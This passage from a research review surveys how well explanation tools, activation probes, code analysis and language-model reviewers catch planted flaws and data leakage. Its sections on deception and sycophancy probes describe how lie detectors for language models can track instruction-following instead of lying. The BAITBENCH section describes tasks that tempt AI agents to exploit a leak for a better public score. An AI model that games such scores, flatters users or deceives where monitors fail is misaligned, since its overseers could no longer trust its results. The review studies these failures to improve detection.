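If malicious and benign prompts contain the same alarming words, counting words should not be enough to tell them apart. XSTest contains such prompts, pairing questions like how to kill a person with questions like how to kill a Python process (a running program). In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes and text-only classifiers on XSTest, always testing them on types of question absent from training. He also tested both on OR-Bench, where benign prompts that sound harmful come from another source.

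Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained on AdvBench and ordinary instructions, then tested on 70 pairs of requests about the same topic. In each pair, one request asks for help with something harmful and the other for legitimate work, such as analysing malware instead of deploying it. These are the AUCs from the three studies that report them for both methods:

| Study | Test | Probes | Text only |
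|---|---|---|---|
| Sadhu and colleagues | Average of 11 held-out datasets | 0.728 | 0.728 |
| Tsatsos | XSTest, new types of question | 0.878 to 0.931 | 0.728 |
| Tsatsos | OR-Bench | 0.669 to 0.840 | 0.640 |
| Schwarz | AdvBench against benign XSTest prompts | 0.996 to 0.999 | 0.976 to 0.987 |
| Schwarz | 70 pairs on the same topic | 0.701 to 0.860 | 0.535 to 0.567 |

Schwarz's two rows are the most useful comparison. Word counts did nearly as well as the probes on the easy test, but on the matched pairs they fell almost to chance while the probes kept a clear lead. The probes were therefore using more than word counts, which wasn't clear from the easy test alone. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also reports that a word-statistics classifier did significantly worse than a probe at spotting high-stakes conversations.

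Despite their lead in AUC, these probes flag too many harmless requests to be good filters. With thresholds set on the easy data, Schwarz's probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in the matched pairs, but they also blocked between 69% and 99% of the legitimate ones. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Both sets of probes seem to respond partly to dangerous topics, not just to dangerous requests.

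### Deception probes and the instruction to lie

Deception probes have a different weakness, which comes from how researchers create the examples. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) used training data in which a model is told to be honest or deceptive. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the model's response is the same factual statement in both cases, and the probe learns to predict which instruction came before it. The probe therefore can't use the words of the response to tell the cases apart, but the labels record which instruction the model received rather than whether it was deceptive.

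*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that probes of this kind can still tell the two instructions apart when the response states nothing and so can't be a lie. A high score on such data is therefore not, by itself, evidence of lie detection. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had raised a related doubt in their Alignment Forum summary, *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes*. They noted that the probe responds much less to text unrelated to deception, so it may partly detect the subject of deception. *Position* (2026) later found that these probes often give false alarms on honest sarcasm and recitation.

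*Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, an independent check on five smaller models, found average AUCs of 0.88 to 0.91 when probes were trained and tested on examples from the same deception dataset. The average fell to 0.468, slightly worse than guessing, across 30 tests on a different dataset. This isn't a direct test of the original probes, because these models had 1 to 9 billion parameters and the original work used one with 70 billion.

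The most thorough examination is *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026). They had language models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Most of the eight earlier probes they tested separated the true answers from the false ones well, with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94 for Llama 3.3 70B. But all the false answers and none of the true ones followed an instruction to play the character, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting the instruction. When they put both answers after the same instruction, one probe's AUC fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and another's from 0.901 to 0.328, while others hardly changed.

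They suspected that some probes were detecting disobedience, because a model trained to be honest is usually breaking a rule when it lies. To separate lying from disobedience, they asked for the answers to sums in square brackets. They then put the correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, so the true answer broke the instruction. All but one of the earlier probes ranked the answers worse than chance, and the exception tended to give reversed scores on the other tests. This is strong evidence that these probes had learned to associate truth with following instructions.

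Probes for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, detect it only slightly better than word counts do. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), counting words in the responses gave an AUC 0.01 to 0.03 below the probe's for Gemma-3-12B and 0.03 to 0.08 below it for Llama-3.1-8B.

Better training data seems to help more than Fomin's remedies, which mostly reweighted the existing prompts or removed information from them. von Klinski and colleagues added examples in which the instruction is to answer falsely, so that an obedient answer is an untruthful one. The probe trained with these examples had an AUC of 0.976 when both answers followed the same instruction, the highest of any they tested. Similarly, Schwarz found that probes trained on matched pairs recovered the distinction between harmful and legitimate requests for all three models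 tested.

This approach works only for cues that somebody has thought of. Von Klinski and colleagues ran three tests for known cues, and one of the older probes on Gemma 4 passed all three almost perfectly. Yet its AUC was 0.171 when the true and false answers followed the same instruction. The researchers conclude that the probe was probably tracking another cue, which they have not yet identified.

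## How often do explanation tools catch a flaw that was planted?

The earlier cases include only flaws that someone found, so they can't show how many flaws an explanation tool misses or how often it flags a sound model. Researchers can measure both by planting a flaw. They add a cue to the training data, confirm that one model relies on it and another doesn't, and run the tool on both. If the tool points to the cue, that counts as a hit for the first model and a false alarm for the second. Both rates are needed because a tool that flagged every model would never miss a flaw.

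Whether a tool exposes a flaw also depends on what the auditor knows beforehand. A tool can help an auditor who already suspects a hospital tag confirm that the model uses it, but give no help to one who has yet to discover the tag. Discovery is harder, and it is usually what's needed when the only sign of a problem is a score that looks too good.

### A tag, stripes and a blurred background

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise ten breeds of dog. They planted one of three cues in the training images, either a hospital-style text tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. The cue appeared in only one class, such as the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

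To check whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to new images and counted how often the answer changed:

$$\text{score} = P\big(f(x+c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's answer for image $x$, $x+c$ is the same image with the cue added, and $j$ is the class that had the cue in training. If a network assigns 200 untagged X-rays to other age groups, and adding the tag moves 180 of them to the pre-puberty group, its score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network flawed if its score was above 0.85, and clean if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

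They then tested three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to one prediction, and for an image the scores form a heatmap. The simplest of the four attribution methods they used, the gradient, measures how much the score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. For concept scores, the user names a concept and collects images that show it. The method, called TCAV, finds the direction in the network's activations that separates those images from others, and measures whether moving in that direction raises the score for a class. Influence functions rank the training images by how much each one affected a prediction.

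For heatmaps, they used a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. It gave them three measures:

- Known cue: on images with the cue, how closely does the flawed network's heatmap match an ideal one that highlights only the cue? Higher is better.
- Cause for concern: on images without the cue, how closely do the flawed and clean networks' heatmaps match? A high score means that nothing would alert an auditor who had only such images.
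- False alarm: on images with the cue, how closely do the flawed and clean networks' heatmaps match? A high score means that a clean network looks as if it uses the cue.

A variant of the last measure compares the clean network's heatmap with the ideal one directly. These are the results for bone age:

| Measure | Cue | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
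| Known cue | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known cue | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Cause for concern | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm | Blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Clean network against the ideal heatmap | Tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the network used it, but they also highlighted it considerably when the network ignored it. The problem was worse for the dog photographs, where the clean network's gradient heatmap matched the ideal slightly better (0.76) than the flawed network's did (0.71). A bright tag on one of these heatmaps was therefore no evidence that the network relied on the tag. Guided backpropagation was best at finding the tag, but it also had the highest false-alarm scores.

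All four methods did poorly on blur. This result is somewhat uncertain because another table in the paper's appendix lists values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same measure on the bone-age networks with blur. But concept scores also failed to detect blur, even when the researchers tested for it directly, which supports the main conclusion.

The cause-for-concern scores are hard to interpret. For the tag, three of the four methods scored below 0.4, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale. At face value, this means the flawed network's heatmaps differed from the clean network's even on ordinary X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the heatmaps wouldn't reveal an unknown cue. They are probably right, because an auditor normally has no clean network for comparison and, even with one, couldn't tell from the difference what was wrong. The scores would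 be easier to interpret if we knew how similar the heatmaps of two clean networks are.

This measure also assumes that the auditor never sees an image with the cue. An auditor with the training data would have seen many tagged X-rays, all from the same age group, and could have become suspicious without any explanation tool.

Concept scores were better at avoiding false alarms. When the researchers tested for the tag and the stripes, the scores detected them in the flawed networks and didn't flag them in clean ones. But when the researchers tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the flawed and clean networks looked alike, so a user has to think of the tag before the method can find it. One proposed remedy is to automatically cut images into segments and use those as concepts. In Adebayo and colleagues' test, the segmentation isolated the tag in only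 25% of the images, and it didn't work for stripes or blur.

Influence functions had a similar limitation. If the auditor started from a tagged image, the flawed network's most influential training images tended to have tags too. However, a common quality check for this method, the share of influential images that belong to the correct class, was higher for flawed networks, so an auditor who relied on it could have trusted a flawed network more.

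### What 200 people made of the explanations

The similarity scores don't show what a person would conclude, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a user study. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Answers ranged from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants had a warning about possible spurious cues and others didn't. The medians were:

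| Explanation | No warning, clean model | No warning, flawed model | Warning, clean model | Warning, flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the flawed model. With a warning, only the group that saw concept scores rejected it, with a median of 2. This is the best result in the study but also the easiest case, because someone had already included the planted cue among the concepts.

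Among people without a warning, those who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated the flawed model one point lower than the clean one, while those who saw no explanation rated both the same. The explanations may therefore have made some people hesitate, although a median of 3 wouldn't stop anyone from using the model. A one-point difference is also weak evidence, since people with a warning and no explanation rated the flawed model one point higher than the clean one.

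### A classifier that reads explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that these measures are hard to interpret and can't be compared between different kinds of explanation. They applied the known-cue measure to artificial heatmaps for simple shapes. Heatmaps that were perfect by design scored 1.000, and random noise scored 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so the measure seems to depend heavily on the kind of images compared. This is a good reason not to rely on the exact similarity scores, though it doesn't affect the user study.

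Their alternative replaces the human reader with a classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 flawed and 100 clean networks to recognise shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell flawed networks from clean ones using the explanations from 70 of each kind, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 50% means the explanations didn't help it do better than chance.

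They repeated this for three cues: a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. The hardest images for the classifier should be those that lack the cue and belong to a class that never had it. The ranges in this table cover the three cues:

| Explanation | 2D shapes, all images | 2D shapes, hardest images | 3D shapes, all images | 3D shapes, hardest images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
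| Heatmaps | 72–83% | 59–69% | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 71–86% | 68–87% | 62–84% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 58–65% | 57–72% | 56–64% |

For 3D shapes, the classifier could almost always identify a flawed network from a single heatmap, even on images unrelated to the cue. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign in those heatmaps that would let a person do the same.

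This result is consistent with the user study because the two tested different things. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether a person with one model would notice a flaw, while Cardozo and colleagues asked whether a classifier could learn to detect one from the explanations. Their classifier learned from 140 labelled networks and was tested on the same cue it had learned from. To build such a detector for a real audit, someone would need to know the cue already so they could plant it in the training networks. The method would be more useful for discovery if a classifier trained on squares and stripes could also recognise networks that rely on noise.

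To get near-perfect scores, the classifier only had to find some consistent difference between two sets of networks. That difference may have more to do with how the researchers trained the two sets than with reliance on a cue in general.

### The same test with planted words

Text is an easier case than a blurred background, because a cue can be a single word and a heatmap can highlight it. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted invented words in film reviews and Wikipedia comments, in three ways:

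- One word gives away the label.
- One word gives away the label, but only if another planted word is also present.
- Two words both appear, and their order gives away the label.

The last two imitate cues that occur in real data. Models that classify film reviews can learn to ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "7 / 10", where neither number is informative without the other.

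The researchers added enough texts with planted words to make each dataset 20% larger. They tested the models on texts where only the planted words predicted the label. Models that had trained on the planted words were at least 99.7% accurate, while models that hadn't were right half the time. On ordinary text, training on the planted words lowered average accuracy by no more than 0.6 percentage points, so a normal test would not have revealed the problem.

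Bastings and colleagues knew which words mattered because they had planted them, so they could score an attribution method by how many of those words it ranked at the top and how far down the ranking they had to look to find them all. Some of the most popular versions of attribution methods did poorly even on simple cues. A method that other researchers had considered too simplistic worked very well for BERT, a widely used language model. Technical choices that a user might never think about, such as whether to explain the model's probability or the raw score used to compute it, could change the result considerably.

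In one example, they applied four common explanation methods to the same prediction about a film review. One gave the word "eastwood" the highest importance, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth ranked it in between. A developer who suspected that the model relied on actors' names could have found evidence for or against this, depending on which method they used.

Bastings and colleagues suggest a sensible way to choose an explanation tool. The developer plants a cue similar to the suspected one, then uses whichever tool finds the planted cue best. This makes confirmation more reliable, but the developer has to guess the type of cue. It also works only for cues that a highlight can show. Even a simple grammatical rule would be hard to recognise from a dozen highlighted words.

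### Sorting heatmaps into groups

An auditor who looks at heatmaps one by one may never see a cue that only some images contain. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) is one of the few tools designed to discover such cues. It computes a heatmap for every image and groups similar heatmaps. If a network classifies some horses by their shape and others by a photographer's watermark, their heatmaps should form separate groups.

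Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested whether explanation tools catch planted flaws under difficult but realistic conditions. Most of their datasets had only 1,000 images for training and validation, and very few of these broke the link between the planted cue and the class. In the most strongly biased version of each dataset, the cue matched the class in 98% of images. The networks appeared highly accurate in ordinary validation. One that classified tissue samples as healthy or cancerous was 99.0% accurate on validation images with the same bias, but 55.3% accurate on a test set in which the cue no longer predicted the class.

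Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to label which images had the cue. They counted the result as usable for five of the nine dataset versions:

| Task | Cue | Versions with usable labels | Correct labels in the rare groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 2 of 2 | 82–100% |
| Smiling faces | How solid a watermark is | 1 of 2 | 20% and 58% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 0 of 2 | |
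| Cancer in tissue samples | Colour of one hospital's images | 1 of 2 | 82% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle (not planted) | 1 of 1 | 63% and 76% |

The last column shows what share of the images SpRAy put in the rare group belonged there. For the smiling faces, SpRAy put 30 images in a group that should have contained ten. It correctly included six of the ten exceptions (20% of the 30 images) and wrongly included 24 other images.

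Delzer and Bender inspected many plots and drew the groups for these results by hand, because automatic grouping almost never produced usable labels. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could have done the same.

Some of SpRAy's apparent failures may have been real flaws in the data, though. In one version of the tissue data, it grouped images by a black bar that happened to appear only in healthy samples, so the bar was a real shortcut that nobody had planted. In the hair-colour data, it grouped faces by background colour, which had probably also become linked to hair colour by chance. Both would count as errors if only the planted cue were scored as correct. This is a general weakness of planted-flaw tests on real data, because a supposed false alarm can be a flaw that the researchers didn't know about.

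The most consistent method for repairing the networks, counterfactual knowledge distillation, didn't require labels for the cue. It alters each image just enough to change the network's answer, and a teacher judges whether the right answer has changed too. If the network switches from "not smiling" to "smiling" because the watermark became bolder, the teacher rejects the switch, and the altered image goes into the training data with its original label. On the symmetric version of the squares task, the method raised the average accuracy across the four combinations of class and cue from 51.1% to 94.5%, but it made no difference on one version of the tissue data.

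This approach may be better than heatmaps for discovering flaws, since the teacher only has to recognise a smile and doesn't need to think of the watermark. But Delzer and Bender used a network trained on unbiased data as the teacher, so their experiment doesn't show how well a person would do.

### Data scientists and a spike at age 38

The tests so far used images and text, while most readable surrogates work on tables. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted from US census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Six of them studied an additive model, the kind that shows one curve per feature, and five studied SHAP scores for a black box. The researchers had planted four faults in the data:

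| Fault | Found by |
|---|---|
| Age replaced with the average, 38, for 10% of people with high incomes | 4 of 11 |
| Level of education included twice, in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Weekly working hours divided into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three different names | 1 of 11 |

Together, the participants found 11 of 44 faults, or 25%. Even that figure is generous, because the researchers asked directly about the affected features, such as the relationship between age and income, and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a success. An auditor without those questions would first have had to work out which curve to examine.

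The first fault is a leak. The researchers replaced ages with 38 only for people with high incomes, so being exactly 38 became a sign of a high income. The model's predictions spiked at that age, much as they did at filled-in values in the hospital data. Seven of the 11 participants missed the fault, even though it should be the ideal case for a readable model. One participant using the additive model noticed the spike but accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

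Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but no more likely to express suspicion about it and no less likely to consider it ready for use. About two thirds of all respondents rated the model as ready. People with more experience, and those who read the charts more accurately, tended to give lower ratings.

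People who used the additive model answered more questions about the charts correctly than people who used SHAP, and they found the task less demanding. But few people understood either tool in depth, and only 1.9% could accurately explain what the score on a feature's curve meant.

Showing people how a model works can make them worse at spotting its mistakes. Kaur and colleagues describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who varied how many features a model used and whether people could see how it worked. People could more easily predict what a model would do if it had few features. But when they could see too much of its workings, they sometimes followed it when it was wrong, apparently because they were overloaded with information.

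### How much a reader has to see

Kaur and colleagues' study had no group that saw clean data, so we can't calculate a false-alarm rate from it. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022; not the Chen who studied the hospital data) recreated the fault with the ages and also included clean datasets. They first trained an algorithm to stand in for the user. It had to use the model's predictions and explanations for a number of people in the census data to decide whether the dataset had the fault. They then gave the same task to 80 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, with 20 workers for each type of explanation.

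| Explanation | Algorithm, 1 record | Algorithm, 10 records | Algorithm, 100 records | Algorithm, 1,000 records | People, 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 63.2% | 84.0% | 99.8% | 100% | 67.4% |
| Additive model | 64.8% | 87.7% | 100% | 100% | 64.4% |
| LIME | 55.2% | 56.9% | 64.5% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Predictions only | 57.5% | 57.4% | 58.2% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

One explanation is rarely enough to reveal the flaw, because people have to compare several to see it. A high score for age 38 looks normal until one sees much lower scores for ages 37 and 39. This is a good reason to prefer tools that summarise the whole dataset, such as a curve or a tree, over tools that explain one prediction at a time. Chen and colleagues gave the workers all 1,000 explanations in a single set of scatter plots for this reason.

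LIME, which fits a small linear model around each prediction, did much worse than the other two tools. Its explanations seem to have lost most of the information, since even the algorithm couldn't do well with them. With SHAP and the additive model, the algorithm made no mistakes with 1,000 records, but people still got about a third of their answers wrong. People did significantly better with either of these tools than with LIME or no explanation, and the two tools did not differ significantly.

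The workers had also practised on 15 datasets with feedback on their answers, which gave them a chance to learn what the fault looked like. The study therefore tested whether they could recognise a known fault. The accuracy figures don't show whether workers more often missed the fault or raised false alarms.

### Extracted trees

None of these experiments tested an extracted decision tree, so they provide no detection or false-alarm rate for one. Trustee's seven case studies can't supply these rates either. The additive models are the closest substitute because they are also readable and summarise a whole table. But a tree would show the spike at 38 as a pair of thresholds, perhaps far down a branch, which a reader might find easier or harder to notice than a spike on a curve.

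In the table below, "Yes" means the user or researcher knew which cue or kind of fault to look for, or had been warned that there might be one. Ratings are medians on the five-point scale, where a lower rating for a flawed model is better.

| Tool | Planted flaw | Warned? | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps, without users | Tag | Yes | Similarity to the ideal: 0.47–0.88 | Clean models: 0.41–0.81 |
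| Heatmaps, without users | Blur | Yes | Similarity to the ideal: 0.13–0.35 | Clean models not compared with the ideal |
| Heatmaps, with users | Cue in dog photographs | No | Flawed model rated 3 | Clean model rated 4 |
| Heatmaps, with users | Cue in dog photographs | Yes | Flawed model rated 3 | Clean model rated 4 |
| Concept scores, with users | Cue in dog photographs | No | Flawed model rated 3 | Clean model rated 4 |
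| Concept scores, with users | Cue in dog photographs | Yes | Flawed model rated 2 | Clean model rated 3 |
| Influential images, with users | Cue in dog photographs | Either | Flawed model rated 3 | Clean model rated 3 |
| Heatmaps, read by a classifier | Square, stripe or noise | Trained on the same cue | 72–100% accuracy | Included in accuracy |
| SpRAy | Four planted cues in images | Yes | Usable labels in 4 of 8 versions | Up to 80% of a rare group wrong |
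| Additive model or SHAP, with data scientists | Four faults in census data | No, but asked about the affected feature | 11 of 44 | Not measured |
| SHAP, with online workers | Replaced ages | Practised on examples | 67% accuracy | Included in accuracy |
| Additive model, with online workers | Replaced ages | Practised on examples | 64% accuracy | Included in accuracy |
| LIME, with online workers | Replaced ages | Practised on examples | 48% accuracy | Included in accuracy |
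| Extracted tree | Not tested in these experiments | | Unknown | Unknown |

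## Which checks catch what surrogates miss?

Nobody seems to have measured how often an extracted tree exposes a flaw, and the same is true of most of the alternatives. Measured detection rates exist mainly for automated code analysis and for language models acting as reviewers. For the other checks, one has to infer what they can find from how they work:

| Check | Can find | Misses | Main cost |
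|---|---|---|---|
| Group hold-out | Related records, and cues that differ between groups | Features that give away the outcome in every group | Retraining once per group |
| Duplicate search | Copied and nearly identical records | Everything else | Little for exact copies, more for near copies |
| Rerunning and reading the code | Mistakes in splitting, preprocessing and scoring | Most problems in how people collected the data | Working code, the data and expert time |
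| Automated code analysis | A few standard mistakes in procedure | Revealing features and badly grouped splits | Seconds or minutes per file |
| Shuffled labels | Steps that use the test labels | Revealing features and shortcuts | Several complete reruns |
| Fresh data from a new site | Most causes of an inflated score | Features that reveal the outcome there too | Collecting and labelling new cases |
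| Documentation | Problems that the researchers notice while answering | False or mistaken answers | Time to fill in and verify |

### Splits, duplicates and shuffled labels

A surrogate can't reveal a cue that has no readable feature, such as the way a particular person moves, but group hold-out can still expose it. Varga (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, examined a system that recognises people's gestures to a rescue drone. Its developers recorded six people, used 90% of the samples for training and 10% for testing, and reported about 99% accuracy. A random split would put samples from all six people in both the training and test sets. Keeping all of one person's samples out of training would test the system on someone new. Varga inferred the leak from the published description, so its effect on the score is unknown.

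Group hold-out fails when every group has the same leak. Doctors at every hospital prescribe antibiotics after diagnosing sepsis, so holding out hospitals wouldn't expose antibiotic prescriptions as a leak in a model that predicts sepsis. A test at a new site has the same weakness. If no new site is available, *The effects of data leakage on connectome-based machine learning models* suggests a lockbox, which is data set aside until the final evaluation. A lockbox prevents repeated tuning to the test set, but it contains the same shortcuts as the rest of the data.

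Searching for duplicates catches fewer kinds of problems but takes less work. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (2026) looked for repeated code in SecretBench, a dataset for training detectors of passwords and keys that programmers leave in their code. Duplicates were common, and they distorted the scores of every model. The search has to include near copies as well as exact ones, so the evaluator must choose how similar two records have to be to count as duplicates.

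How much leakage inflates a score depends on how well the model memorises. In Sharma's tests on ordinary tabular data, copying a fifth of the test cases into the training set raised AUC by only 0.015. In *Chasing Shadows* (2025), training a language model on a fifth of the test set raised its F1 for finding software vulnerabilities by 0.08 to 0.11. Nobody can search for duplicates if a language model's original training data are secret, and this secrecy is a common reason to suspect leakage in security research.

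To test the whole procedure, researchers shuffle the labels at random, rerun every step and check whether the score falls to chance. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with 200 records, 10,000 random features and random labels. The code picks the 25 features that best match the labels before it splits the data. The resulting classifier is 76% accurate on the test set, when accuracy without leakage would be about 50%.

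Whether shuffling labels exposes a model that recognises patients depends on how the labels are shuffled. If each record gets a new label independently, such a model gains nothing, because one patient's records now have conflicting labels. Shuffling labels between patients, so that all of a patient's records still share one label, would expose the leak. Neither method would expose a model's reliance on the antibiotics, since shuffling breaks their link to the outcome.

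### Reading and running the code

Kapoor and Narayanan had to read the code behind the civil-war papers as well as rerun it, because an analysis with leakage can reproduce its published score exactly.

*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) shows that reproduction and correctness are only loosely related. An AI agent checked 133 tables and figures from 36 papers, guided by the authors' notes on what their code could reproduce. It failed to reproduce 85 of them, but 68 of those failures didn't justify asking the authors for anything, since the data could be private, for example, or the full experiment could take too long. Three of the 48 successful checks justified a request. After human review, the organisers raised 20 issues with ten papers, including missing code and discrepancies between code and paper. They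 were looking for reproducibility problems in general, so this isn't a detection rate for leakage.

Automated analysis is much faster. Yang and colleagues' program follows the data through a notebook, a file that combines code with its results, and looks for three patterns: the same rows in training and testing, preprocessing that combines training and test data, and repeated use of one test set with no fresh data for a final score. It took about three seconds per notebook and, in the 94 it could process, found 40 of 59 leaks (68%) with one false alarm. Human reading isn't a perfect standard either, since the researcher who first labelled the notebooks made mistakes in seven of 100.

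The program flagged 29.6% of 107,603 public notebooks. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how much each leak changed the score, and some were probably harmless, because rescaling the data before splitting made no difference in Roth's and Sharma's experiments. They also chose not to check for revealing features or badly grouped splits, which can't be detected without knowing what the data mean. The program and a surrogate can therefore each find leaks that the other can't.

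*LeakageDetector* (AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues, 2025), a plugin for a Python editor, also flags leaks and suggests repairs. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) uses a small language model to answer fixed questions about a file, which takes one to two and a half minutes. On Yang and colleagues' labelled notebooks, it found all the preprocessing leaks, but 35% of its warnings about them were false. It found 18% of the cases of repeated testing and none of the overlaps between training and test data. On code from published papers, it gave 21 warnings in its most serious category, which includes leakage, and a stronger language model confirmed only five of them.

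### Language models as reviewers

Varga gave the drone paper to six language models, and all six identified the probable leak. But the prompt included instructions to examine how the researchers had tested the system and whether leakage had affected the results. None of the models received a sound paper for comparison, so the test did not measure how often they raise false alarms.

Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, supplied that comparison. A backtest measures how a trading strategy would have performed on past prices. They wrote 48 pairs of backtests that were identical except for one flaw, such as using future prices, and asked DeepSeek V4 Flash to review the code:

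| Prompt | Flaws found, out of 48 | Clean backtests flagged, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| No list of possible flaws | 35 | 45 |
| A list of eight flaws | 48 | 10 |
| The list, and a note that clean backtests are common | 48 | 0 |

Without the list, the reviewer was nearly useless because it flagged almost everything. It also found only one of the six cases where preprocessing used the whole sample, but all six that used future prices. The performance in the last row appears excellent on a set where half of the backtests were clean, a proportion that a real auditor doesn't know. The result also depends on the model. With the same final prompt, GPT-4o mini found every flaw but also flagged 38 of the 48 clean backtests.

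These were artificial examples with one obvious place to look. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took 1,858 experiments from published machine learning papers, added one flaw to a copy of each design, and showed both versions to a model twice, in opposite orders. Claude Opus 5 chose the original both times for 77.9% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. When it scored each design separately, which is closer to real reviewing, it scored the original higher 68.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Only 2.8% of the added flaws were leakage, so this is mostly evidence about other mistakes.

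Access to the code and logs can make a reviewer much more accurate. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, had a language model look for leakage and three other faults in research done by AI systems. It was right 51% of the time when it had only the finished paper, and 74% when it also had the code and logs.

Combining different checks helps too. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026, a different Dong) planted faults in 140 pieces of scientific data. A program with fixed rules caught 92, a language model caught 65, and together they caught 112. The model also flagged 2.9% of the clean data, while the program flagged none. In another test, 25 reports had false results that matched their supporting files. A program that compared the numbers with those files flagged none of the 25, while the language model flagged 23.

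### Info sheets and REFORMS

In a model info sheet, researchers justify, step by step, why their analysis is free of each type of leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan say that their sheets would have exposed the errors in all four civil-war papers. But they already knew what was wrong with those papers, so four out of four isn't a fair detection rate. They also acknowledge that a sheet can't prevent false claims, and that nobody can verify its claims unless the analysis is reproducible. That is a serious limitation in medicine, where researchers often can't share the data.

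According to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, 19 researchers agreed on the 32 items in REFORMS, which address leakage and also errors of interpretation, such as claiming that a model is ready for clinical use without evidence from elsewhere. They describe a checklist as "far from enough". Nobody seems to have measured how much leakage either document prevents. Both documents may be most useful for making researchers state where a model is supposed to work, which the other checks take as given.

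### Three traps for AI agents

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) presents three artificial tasks that show where surrogates stop being useful. In each task, an AI agent receives a training set and a public test set with 50 numerical features, and is told to get the best public score. The researchers also score the agent's solution on a hidden set without the planted leak.

In the first task, each record belongs to an entity, such as a user or device, and has an identifier for it. Every entity has four training records and one public test record. The number to predict is

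$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

$\beta^{\top}x$ is a weighted sum of the features, and $b_e$ is a fixed offset for entity $e$ that can't be predicted from the features. The weighted sum, the offset and the noise account for about 40%, 40% and 20% of the variance. If the standard deviation of $y$ is 1, a model that uses only the features and learns the weights perfectly still has a typical error of $\sqrt{0.4+0.2} \approx 0.77$. Averaging the entity's four training values gives an error of about $\sqrt{0.2+0.2/4} = 0.5$, because the average includes the offset and most of its noise cancels out. The entities in the hidden set are new, so they have no training values to average.

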